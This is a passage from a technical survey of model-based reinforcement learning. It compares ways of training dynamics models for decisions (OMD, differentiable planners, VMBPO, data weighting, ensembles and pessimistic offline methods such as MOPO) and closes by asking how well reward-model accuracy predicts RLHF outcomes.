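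*Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) shows a weakness of SPO+: its gradient depends on the scale of the predictions, and with large predictions training turns into imitation of the best past decisions. In the two-road example, the slope of SPO+ is −2 whether the wrong road wastes 4 minutes or 4 seconds. If the predicted differences are much larger than the real ones, training pushes equally hard against every wrong choice, regardless of how much worse it is.

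Applications include investment, where *Smart Predict--then--Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026) trains forecasts on the quality of the resulting portfolios. Reinforcement learning is harder for two reasons. The traffic data contain the travel times of both roads, so we can calculate the loss of either choice, but an agent sees only the result of the action it took. An agent's actions also determine which states it faces next.

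### Differentiating through the best policy

Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, apply the two-level idea to dynamics models. Their method, optimal model design (OMD), represents the inner solution by $Q_\theta$, the action values of the best policy in the model. They replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth approximation, and make the policy choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its value. A small change in the model then causes a small change in the policy, and the chain rule gives

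$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Q_\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial Q_\theta}{\partial \theta}$$

Standard policy-gradient methods give $\partial J/\partial\pi$, and $\partial\pi/\partial Q_\theta$ follows from the formula for the policy. The term that is hard to compute is $\partial Q_\theta/\partial\theta$, because the agent finds $Q_\theta$ by repeating the Bellman update many times, and differentiating through every repetition would take a lot of memory and computation.

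The implicit function theorem provides a shortcut. Write the Bellman equation as $f(\theta, Q) = 0$. When $\theta$ changes, $Q$ has to change in a way that keeps $f$ at zero, so

$$\frac{\partial Q_\theta}{\partial \theta} = -\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

This method uses only the final solution, regardless of how the agent found it. For example, with one state, one action, a predicted reward of $\theta$ at every step, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the condition is $f = Q - \theta - 0.9Q = 0$. Then $\partial f/\partial Q = 0.1$ and $\partial f/\partial\theta = -1$, so $dQ/d\theta = -(-1)/0.1 = 10$. Solving the equation directly gives $Q = 10\theta$, which has the same derivative.

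Nikishin and colleagues first tested OMD on a problem with two states and two actions, where they could compute everything exactly. They limited the model's capacity by capping the size of its parameters, and when the cap was too tight for the model to represent the true dynamics, OMD earned a higher return than maximum likelihood. One of its learned models was deterministic although the real environment was random. Such a model can still be ideal for OMD because it only has to give the right Bellman update for one function, the optimal $Q$, whereas value equivalence usually requires this for a set of functions. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) later derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a predictive model to yield an optimal policy.

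Nikishin and colleagues also proved that the error in the optimal $Q$ is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the model's Bellman update. Their bound for maximum likelihood contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 times larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The two bounds can still be similar, because $\epsilon$ is an error in value and can itself be very large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a model predicts them correctly but misplaces 1% of the next-state probability. By their lemma, $\epsilon$ can then be about 1, and both bounds come to about 99 out of a possible 100. OMD's advantage comes from training on $\epsilon$ directly, which lets it ignore errors that don't affect value.

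### Approximations for neural networks

With a neural network for $Q$, the agent can no longer satisfy the Bellman equation in every state, and the matrix to invert has a row for every weight in the network. Nikishin and colleagues therefore simplify the method. The inner level trains the network's weights $w$ on the model's predictions by minimising $L(\theta, w)$, the squared error in the model's Bellman equation. Instead of solving this fully, the agent takes only a few gradient steps (one, in the main cartpole experiments) before each update of the model. The outer level replaces the return with $L^{\text{true}}(w)$, the same squared error on recorded real transitions, because optimising the return itself needed more samples. Finally, they replace the inverse matrix with the identity:

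$$\frac{\partial L^{\text{true}}}{\partial \theta} \approx -\frac{\partial L^{\text{true}}}{\partial w}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\,\partial w}$$

In effect, the agent computes how the weights should change to fit real experience better, then adjusts the model so that training on simulated experience changes them in the same direction.

Neither restoring the inverse matrix nor taking 3 or 10 inner steps gave a significant benefit. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the matrix may be close to singular, or may help only near an exact inner solution that the agent never reaches. The simpler algorithm is convenient in practice, but the theorem only partly explains why it works.

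They tested the simplified method on a version of cartpole with a maximum return of 500, using dynamics networks with as few as one unit in each of two hidden layers. With networks this small, OMD outperformed maximum likelihood. In one run, an agent with a one-unit model reached 500 even though the model predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. A likelihood-trained model of the same size tracked the changes in velocity, but its agent did much worse. The OMD models had a higher squared prediction error than a randomly initialised network.

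OMD also handled states with 16 to 512 added variables of pure noise better. A value-equivalent model, trained on a fixed set of policies and value functions, failed with any of these amounts of noise. Results on half-cheetah were similar.

These tests deliberately put likelihood training at a disadvantage, so they don't show that OMD is better when the network has plenty of capacity. The likelihood-trained agent in half-cheetah was also a simplified version of model-based policy optimization (MBPO), without its usual ensemble of models. OMD tended to overestimate action values, so it needed double Q-learning, which uses two value networks to limit this bias. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that training a model for high returns makes the bias worse.

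### Differentiating through a planner

The same idea works for agents that plan while acting. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos, Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) uses a planner that approximates the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic, solves that easier problem, and repeats from the new plan until the plan stops changing. Solving one more linear-quadratic problem then gives the derivative of the plan with respect to the dynamics model and the cost. This avoids differentiating through every planner iteration, which takes time proportional to the number of iterations.

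Amos and colleagues trained a model through its planner to imitate an expert rather than to maximize return. Their loss was the difference between the planner's actions and the expert's, so training required an expert but no measurements of reward. In one experiment, the expert controlled a pendulum with damping and wind, neither of which the learner's model could represent. The model trained to predict the next state made slightly better predictions, but the one trained through the planner led to better imitation of the expert.

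The gradients were less dependable than this result suggests. In a linear system where the learner could have recovered the true dynamics, half the trials got stuck in a local minimum, with a learned model far from the true one. The derivative is also usually wrong if the planner stops before its plan has converged. Amos and colleagues say this often happens with neural network dynamics models, the usual choice in reinforcement learning.

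### One objective for the model and the policy

OMD gives the model and the policy separate objectives and nests one inside the other. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy on the same objective, a lower bound on the real return.

A one-step example shows how the bound works. Suppose an action gives a reward of 9 with probability 0.25 and a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, so its expected reward is 3. Let $p$ be the true probability of each outcome and $q$ the model's. Then

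$$\log \sum_{s'} p\,r = \log \sum_{s'} q\,\frac{p\,r}{q} \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} q\Big[\log r + \log\frac{p}{q}\Big]$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is an average over the model's outcomes, so the agent can estimate it in simulation. The term $\log(p/q)$ penalizes outcomes that the model makes too likely.

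For whole episodes with positive rewards, Eysenbach and colleagues replace the reward with

$$\tilde{r} = (1-\gamma)\log r(s,a) + \log\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{q(s' \mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

For any policy and model, the expected discounted sum of $\tilde{r}$ in the model is provably no greater than the logarithm of the expected real return, so a high sum guarantees a high real return.

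The model that maximises this bound is optimistic. In the example, the best $q$ is proportional to $p\,r$, so it gives the reward of 9 a probability of 0.75 instead of the true 0.25. Simulating with the original rewards would then give an average of 7 instead of the true 3. But the correction exactly cancels this optimism. The good outcome scores $\log 9 + \log(0.25/0.75) = \log 3$, and the bad one scores $\log 1 + \log(0.75/0.25) = \log 3$, so the bound equals the logarithm of the true expected reward.

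In longer problems, the best model weights each trajectory's true probability by its return, although the bound may no longer be exact. Wei and colleagues describe another method, which corrects simulated returns for the model's errors. It arrives at the same weighting because that weighting gives the estimate with the lowest variance.

The agent doesn't know $p$, so it trains a classifier to distinguish real next states from simulated ones that follow the same state and action. If $C$ is the classifier's probability that a transition is real, $C/(1-C)$ estimates $p/q$. With the optimistic model in the example, a perfect classifier would give the reward of 9 a 25% chance of being real, and the ratio would be one third, as it should be. Training alternates between three updates:

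- The policy learns to maximise the corrected reward in simulation.
- The model learns to produce next states that have high value and that the classifier mistakes for real ones.
- The classifier learns to recognise the new model's output.

The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal, which a trained network won't be.

In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent sometimes slips in a random direction, this method learned faster than Q-learning with the true dynamics. The slips in its learned model mostly moved the agent towards the goal, which probably made the rare reward easier to find. In another grid, the model had to make the same predictions for every state in a 3-by-3 block, so it could not represent the walls properly. The agent still reached the goal because the classifier penalised simulated moves near the walls. Without that penalty, the agent tried to walk through a wall and failed.

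On simulated robots, however, the penalty hurt performance by discouraging the agent from exploring places where the model was wrong. For these tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues removed the penalty from the policy's reward but still trained the model with the new objective. With this change, the lower bound no longer applies, and the model and policy no longer share an objective.

The remaining comparison does isolate the effect of the model's training, because it used the same policy updates as MBPO. The new objective did about as well as MBPO's maximum likelihood on three locomotion tasks and better on all four manipulation tasks. A value-aware loss and a value-weighted likelihood, both tested on one manipulation task, did poorly. The researchers think the new model did better at manipulation because adversarial training predicted contact between objects more accurately. If so, the result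 supports adversarial training as a way to fit dynamics more than it supports training the model and policy together. The models were somewhat optimistic, though. In a pushing task, the simulated puck moved towards the robot arm before the arm touched it.

### An earlier objective that favours risk

Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, had already trained a model and policy on one objective. Their method, VMBPO, also learns optimistic dynamics, but it weights outcomes by exponentiated value. Chow and colleagues correctly describe the objective as a lower bound on a log-likelihood. That log-likelihood is

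$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta R}\big] \;\ge\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}[R]$$

where $R$ is the return and $\eta$ is a positive constant. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this quantity is an upper bound on the (scaled) expected return, so a high score does not guarantee a high return. It also favours policies whose returns vary widely.

At $\eta = 1$, the earlier gamble scores about 7.6 even though its average reward is 3, so an agent maximising this objective would choose it over a guaranteed 7. A smaller $\eta$ reduces the problem. At $\eta = 0.1$, the gamble is equivalent to a guaranteed 3.7. Eysenbach and colleagues confirmed the effect in a three-state problem, where VMBPO moved to a state with slightly higher rewards even though wind blew the agent out of it half the time. Their own method chose the safer state and earned more.

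The bias matters less when outcomes are nearly deterministic, as in many simulated robot tasks. Chow and colleagues reported that VMBPO had good sample efficiency on such tasks, but the simplified version of the method in *Mismatched No More* later outperformed it on all three locomotion tasks.

### Costs and recent applications

All these methods need more computation than ordinary model training. OMD needs second derivatives, VMBPO uses eight neural networks, and training through a planner requires solving an optimisation problem for every example.

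*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) extends OMD to teams of agents that send each other messages. The method approximates the inverse matrix numerically instead of dropping it. Amoh and colleagues also proved that under certain conditions training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, though such a point need not be a good model. Training can also fail if the value network ignores the messages, because no gradient then reaches the part of the system that writes them. They added a loss term to prevent this.

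Their system won 59% to 78% of battles on four maps in the game StarCraft. SeqComm, an earlier communication method, won 45% to 65%, and plain OMD won 31% to 52%. The systems differ in more than how they train the model, so the gain of 13 to 15 percentage points over SeqComm does not isolate the effect of decision-focused training. Plain OMD came last on every map, so training the model for decisions was not enough by itself to match SeqComm.

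Differentiable planners have gone further in robotics. *Imperative MPC* (2025) trains a drone's attitude controller through one, and *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) uses one for simulated driving. Hartmann and Naghizadeh first train a neural network by reinforcement learning, then replace its final layer with a planner that has explicit constraints for road edges and other cars. The new controller drives in simulation while learning to copy the original network's actions. It matched or beat the original on all three sets of test scenes, and it left the road 16% to 26% less often on unfamiliar scenes. For the larger of two networks, this extra training took at most 30% of the original training time.

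This works at scale partly because it avoids the hardest parts of the problem. The planner uses a standard formula for the car's motion, learns only costs and targets, and trains by imitation. Hartmann and Naghizadeh chose imitation because training such planners by reinforcement learning has either taken a lot of computation or been limited to small navigation tasks. They cite a much more efficient method from 2026, but it needs a differentiable simulator and reward function. Faster solvers on graphics processors have reduced the computation needed for planning, but planning still takes more than running a simple network.

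Training for return also requires suitable real data. OMD's outer loss needs recorded rewards, while a dynamics model trained by likelihood can learn from transitions without them. Both losses are computed only on recorded transitions.

Like a value-equivalent model, a model trained for return may need retraining for a new task. The cartpole model that predicted an almost constant velocity, for example, could not help an agent control the cart's speed. Optimistic models may transfer better. In Eysenbach and colleagues' gridworld, reusing one did not slow learning on dissimilar tasks and sometimes sped it up on difficult, similar ones. Engineers also lose a simple way to find faults, because poor predictions no longer mean that something has gone wrong.

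## How much do relevant data and caution about uncertainty help?

An agent can also keep the likelihood loss and either train the model on more relevant data or limit how far it relies on the model's predictions. Both approaches have produced large gains on simulated robots, and both are easier to add to an existing agent than a value-aware loss. They reduce or avoid the model's errors regardless of which errors affect decisions.

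### Collecting data with the current policy

The cautious policy described earlier takes the risky action once in every 100 choices, so a planner that always takes it depends on predictions about it 100 times as often as it appears in the data. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure this mismatch with a coefficient $C(\pi)$. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often policy $\pi$ produces a pair and how often the data contain it.

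They first considered an agent that fits one model to a fixed dataset and plans with it. Rewritten for rewards instead of costs, their result is that the planned policy $\hat\pi$ compares with any other policy $\pi'$ as follows:

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{C(\hat\pi) + C(\pi')}{2}\, K\, \epsilon_{\text{model}}, \qquad K = \frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the planner falls short of $\pi'$ inside the model, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the average summed difference between true and predicted next-state probabilities, and $R$ is the range of possible rewards. The coefficient $C(\pi')$ is unavoidable, because we can't expect any agent to match a policy whose behaviour the data hardly cover. The problem is $C(\hat\pi)$, because nobody knows $\hat\pi$ in advance and the planner tends to choose actions that the model overrates,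 often ones with little data.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to collect data in rounds. In each round, half the new transitions come from the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations. The agent then refits the model to all the data so far and plans again. No state and action can now be more than twice as common in the current policy's behaviour as in that round's data, so $C(\hat\pi)$ drops out:

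$$J(\pi') - J(\bar\pi) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + C(\pi')\, K\, \epsilon_{\text{model}}$$

Running $\bar\pi$ means following a policy chosen at random from all the rounds, so the best of those policies does at least as well. Both error terms are now averages over the rounds. With a suitable method of updating the model, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ approaches the error of the best available model on all the data collected, even if no available model matches the true dynamics.

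So either the agent finds a good policy, or no model in its class predicts the collected data well. An agent that fits its model only once can fail even when a good model is available. But the standard for predicting well is very high, since $K$ is 9,900 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$.

Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, using linear models. In two versions of a hovering task, collecting data in rounds worked with all three sources of exploration they tried, while fitting the model once worked with only one. The agent eventually hovered better than the expert controller. An earlier method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first, then stopped improving. This supports the even split, because expert data can have little effect on the fitted model when they make up only a small part of the total.

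### Weighting the data already collected

An agent that learns in rounds accumulates transitions from policies it has abandoned. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2022), in *Live in the Moment*, found that a model trained on all of them predicted worse for the current policy than for past policies on average. Training the model until it converged did not close the gap. One remedy is to give each transition a weight $\omega_i$ in the likelihood:

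$$\max_\theta \sum_i \omega_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

Lambert and colleagues' weights in 2020 required an expert's trajectory. Later methods calculate them from the agent's own policy.

Policy-adapted dynamics model learning (PDML), the method in *Live in the Moment*, gives all the transitions from an old policy $\pi_j$ the same weight, which depends on how close that policy is to the current one:

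$$\omega_j \propto \frac{1}{\xi_j}, \qquad \xi_j = \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

$D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If two old policies are at distances of 0.1 and 0.4 from the current policy, the closer one gets four times the weight. The current policy is at distance zero from itself, so PDML sets its weight separately and makes it at least as large as any other.

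The table compares the returns of three agents that differ only in how they weight the data. MBPO (model-based policy optimization, 2019) weights all transitions equally. The middle column shows the best of four versions that give older transitions less weight.

| Simulated robot | Equal weights (MBPO) | Weights by age | PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
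| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

Weighting data by age alone gave 30% to 60% of PDML's gain, so much of the benefit comes from favouring recent data. PDML also predicted better for the current policy, as intended. Wang and colleagues warn that such a model may generalise less well and be less suited to tasks that need a lot of exploration.

Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching*, weight individual transitions instead of whole policies. Their method, TOM, aims for the current policy to produce each transition $(s,a,s')$ as often in the model as in reality. Write $d_\theta$ and $d$ for these two sets of frequencies. For positive rewards, an argument like Eysenbach and colleagues' gives a lower bound on the real return:

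$$\log J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{d_\theta}[\log r(s,a)] - D_f(d_\theta \,\|\, d) + \text{constant}$$

$D_f$ is a measure of difference at least as large as the KL divergence. The policy learns to raise the expected log reward, and the model learns to reduce $D_f$. Simulating the policy every time the model changes would be slow and inaccurate, so TOM approximates the model's part of the objective by weighting recorded transitions:

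$$\omega(s,a,s') = g\Big(\log\frac{d(s,a,s')}{d_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,s')} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\tilde{Q}(s',a')\big] - \tilde{Q}(s,a)\Big)$$

Here $d_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the frequency of the transition in the whole dataset, and $g$ is an increasing function that depends on the choice of $D_f$. A classifier estimates the ratio by learning to tell the latest 1,000 transitions from the rest. The function $\tilde{Q}$ keeps the weighted frequencies consistent, so that the agent doesn't leave a state more often than it arrives there. It is unrelated to the task's reward.

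On the Humanoid robot, TOM earned at least 60% more reward than MBPO, and it did best overall on four of five robots. This evidence is limited because each result comes from only four runs and the score is the best average return so far, which hides any later collapse. Ma and colleagues also compared TOM with an early version of PDML, but their implementation weighted data by age, so the comparison doesn't show that TOM beats PDML's distance weights.

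The TOM paper showed that the age of data is an imperfect guide to its relevance. Its experiment used a dataset that began with random behaviour, followed by data from a policy at successive stages of training. When TOM weighted this dataset for the fully trained policy, it gave low weights to the random half, and the weights began to rise well before the final stage. Both papers also reported better results than VaGraM, the value-weighted method. But they mostly used networks of the standard size, and VaGraM's own paper had shown no advantage for it on Hopper at that size.

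A policy may have nothing left to learn in a region that it often visits. D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, therefore give more weight to transitions that can change the policy. Their method, GAMPS, learns from a fixed dataset collected by a known policy $\pi_b$, and weights the transition at step $t$ of a trajectory by

$$\omega_t = \gamma^t \;\prod_{l=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_l \mid s_l)}{\pi_b(a_l \mid s_l)} \;\sum_{l=0}^{t} \big\|\nabla \log \pi(a_l \mid s_l)\big\|$$

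The discount reduces the weight of later steps. The product is large when the current policy is more likely than the old one to take the recorded actions. The sum is large when small changes to the policy's parameters would greatly change the probabilities of those actions. D'Oro and colleagues proved that the error in the policy gradient has an upper limit that depends on the model's KL divergence, averaged with these weights. The agent uses the model only to estimate action values and takes the states from real data.

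They tested GAMPS in a 5-by-5 grid where each move has opposite effects in the upper and lower areas. The policy was fixed in the lower area, and the model's only input was the action, so it could not represent both areas. Maximum likelihood fitted a mixture of the two. GAMPS concentrated on fitting the area where the policy could still improve, and earned higher returns with every amount of data tested. It also did best in a minigolf game and on a simulated swimmer.

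The product of ratios makes GAMPS unstable when the new policy moves far from the old one. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 10 recorded actions, the product is 1,024, and a few trajectories can dominate the training.

### Ensembles and short simulations

Even a model trained on relevant data has errors that a planner can exploit. A common protection is an ensemble, a set of networks each trained on a different random sample of the same data. In the earlier example, a planner chose between one good action sequence and 100 worthless ones, and a single model made some worthless sequence look best 90% of the time. If the planner averages the predictions of four equally accurate models with independent errors, the rate falls to 0.3%. If all four models make the same errors, the rate stays at 90%, and comparing their predictions doesn't reveal the errors.

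MBPO, from *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), combines an ensemble of networks with short simulations. Each simulation starts from a recorded real state and follows the current policy for $k$ steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step. The agent then trains its policy on the simulated transitions.

Their theory shows the trade-off in choosing $k$. Let $J_k(\pi)$ be the return estimated with these simulations, $\epsilon_\pi$ the largest total variation distance between the current and data-collecting policies in any state, and $\epsilon_m$ the model's error under the current policy. Their bound simplifies to

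$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_k(\pi) - 2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\, \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\, \epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Longer simulations reduce the error from starting in states an old policy visited, but they add model error, $\epsilon_m$. After $k$ steps, one more improves the bound only if $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.9\,\epsilon_\pi$, the best length is 11 steps. If $\epsilon_m$ is as large as $\epsilon_\pi$, the best length is zero, so the agent should not use the model.

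An agent usually knows its model's error only on old data. In the worst case, the error under the new policy is the old error plus $2\epsilon_\pi$, a sum that is always greater than $\epsilon_\pi$. Under this assumption, the theory always rules out using the model. Janner and colleagues justified using it by measuring how fast the error actually grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the model had more training data.

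MBPO learned much faster than model-free methods. On the four-legged Ant robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic (SAC), the model-free method it uses to train its policy, did after 3 million. Janner and colleagues then changed one part at a time on Hopper:

- Giving SAC as many updates per real step as MBPO, but no simulated data, sped it up only slightly.
- Simulations of a single step kept much of the benefit. The best schedule lengthened them from one step to 15 during training.
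- Simulations of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse results, and 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

Predicted and real returns were also highly correlated on Hopper, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. If the policy had been exploiting the model, the predictions would have been too high.

These tests don't isolate the effect of the ensemble. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared MBPO with and without an ensemble on two tasks with fixed datasets. Both versions did far better than SAC, so the ensemble was not the main source of the benefit on those tasks.

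Short simulations remain standard practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policy updates often use 5 to 20 times as many simulated transitions as real ones, and calls the real ones an essential protection against model bias. Simulating for the same length from every state may be wasteful, so *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the simulations to where the model seems reliable.

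### Pessimism with a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records, and cannot try out its policy. If it overestimates the value of an action, it never gets the bad result that would correct the estimate. Pessimistic methods lower the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain.

*MOReL* (2020) divides states and actions into known and unknown. A pair counts as unknown if the ensemble's predictions for it differ by more than a threshold, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. A simulation that reaches an unknown pair stops there with a large negative reward. MOPO, from the same year, subtracts a gradual penalty instead:

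$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is an estimate of the model's error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state and reward.

This can change which action the agent chooses. Model A, for example, underestimates the chance of disaster and so values the risky action at 1.56. If we code the disaster as 1 and the good outcome as 0, the model's predicted standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 0.14$. Suppose the safe action has a reward of 1 and no uncertainty. With $\lambda = 1$, the risky action scores 1.42 and the agent still takes it. With $\lambda = 5$, it scores 0.86 and the agent correctly chooses the safe action.

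Yu and colleagues proved that if $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model is never higher than its real return. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the penalised return then satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \big[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi)\big]$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits in the model. This sum should be small for the policy that collected the data, so the agent should do nearly as well as that policy or better.

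The $\lambda$ that guarantees this is usually too large to use. With rewards no larger than 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would subtract 0.99 from the reward, almost all of the maximum. MOPO's users instead choose $\lambda$, and its $u$ is an estimate that may be smaller than the true error.

MOPO is largely MBPO with this penalty added, so comparing the two nearly isolates the penalty's effect. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOPO averaged 37 across 12 datasets and MBPO averaged 24. MOPO did better on 11 of the 12, though the results varied widely between runs.

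The exception was a Hopper dataset that included a million transitions from a fully trained policy. MOPO scored 24 and MBPO 56, while an agent that copied the actions in the data scored 112. MOPO also did poorly on some datasets from a single half-trained policy, scoring 18 on one for the Walker2d robot, where a model-free method scored 81. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains examples of it.

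Penalizing uncertainty doesn't always confine the agent to what is in the data. In one test, the data showed a half-cheetah robot running, and the new task rewarded it for jumping as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO, which uses a penalty, scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO, which doesn't.

Pessimism and weighted data also work together. Wei and colleagues describe a 2022 method, AMPL, that weights transitions by how much more often the current policy visits them than the old one did, and penalises the policy where a classifier can tell simulated transitions from real ones. It outperformed MOPO on most of the standard datasets, and the weights were crucial to its results. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since applied the approach to physical robots, combining a MOPO-style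 penalty with a model trained on long simulations.

### What uncertainty estimates miss

Pessimism depends on recognising where the model is wrong. MOPO's estimate measures the randomness a network predicts in the outcome, which is different from uncertainty due to missing data. A coin flip, for example, stays unpredictable however much data the agent has. Disagreement between networks is a more direct sign of missing data, but *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the MOPO paper tried only the predicted standard deviation. Later work tested the alternatives.

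Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble does not reveal an error they all share. In Talvitie's game Shooter, no single image shows which way a bullseye is moving. Networks that see only one image at a time could agree closely on the same wrong prediction, and more data would make them agree more.

Uncertainty estimates can also become unreliable over long simulations. Brunzema and colleagues found in 2026 that networks trained on one-step likelihood gave worse uncertainty estimates over many steps than networks trained on whole sequences. They tested single networks rather than ensembles, and how the worse estimates affect pessimistic agents is still unknown.

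Even a perfect estimate of prediction error would not show which errors affect the return. MOPO's theory starts from the error in predicted value, the same quantity that value-aware losses measure. Subtracting this from each reward would penalise only errors that affect the return. But the agent doesn't know the true value function, so Yu and colleagues replace this quantity with an upper bound that depends only on how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. As a result, the penalty also applies to errors that don't affect the return.

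Penalizing uncertainty can also make the agent reject a better action because the model can't predict the irrelevant bit. Suppose another action always gives a reward of 2, and the model predicts this reward correctly but can only guess the bit that follows. The predicted standard deviation is 0.5. With $\lambda = 5$, the setting that corrected Model A's mistake, the action scores $2 - 5 \times 0.5 = -0.5$, so the agent takes the safe reward of 1 instead.

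Weighted likelihood has a similar limitation. A weight based on the state and action applies to the whole transition, including its irrelevant parts. Giving more weight to transitions that follow the risky action would still leave Model A with a higher likelihood than Model B, although only Model B leads to the right choice.

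## Does evaluator accuracy predict the language model it trains?

Researchers usually test a dynamics model by how well it predicts recorded transitions, and a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better response higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that ranking accuracy is popular because it requires only preference labels, which people can supply, rather than the ground-truth reward.

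An evaluator's accuracy predicts best-of-N results well. In reinforcement learning, accuracy can identify evaluators bad enough to ruin a language model, but it doesn't reliably predict which of several decent evaluators will train the best model.

A developer could ignore accuracy and train a language model with each candidate evaluator. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the ultimate test, but it costs too much for routine use. The result would also depend on the training algorithm, its settings and the amount of computation, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

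### Early findings

Nobody can measure the ground-truth reward directly, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, simulated it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels each time. Each reward model then served in turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the two agreed on RewardBench, then the most widely used set of test comparisons. They also measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

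$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average ground-truth reward, $\pi_0$ is the original language model, and the other two policies come from optimising against the proxy and the ground truth in the same way. The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

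In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions. Their reward models came from different stages of training and had accuracies between 44% and 77%. For relevance, factuality and completeness, the language models that scored highest were trained with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. This is weak evidence because the scores came from three other reward models with accuracies of only 70% to 78%. The best reward models used in training were about as accurate, so a language model with lower scores may not have been worse.

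Frick and colleagues trained language models with several reward models and entered the language models in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench were correlated with worse language models. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *R-Align* that this experiment used direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of response pairs, so the result may not carry over to PPO.

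### Choosing responses and training on them

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses of reward models on a larger scale. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most domains, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing would get 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so it is unlikely that any model saw them in training.

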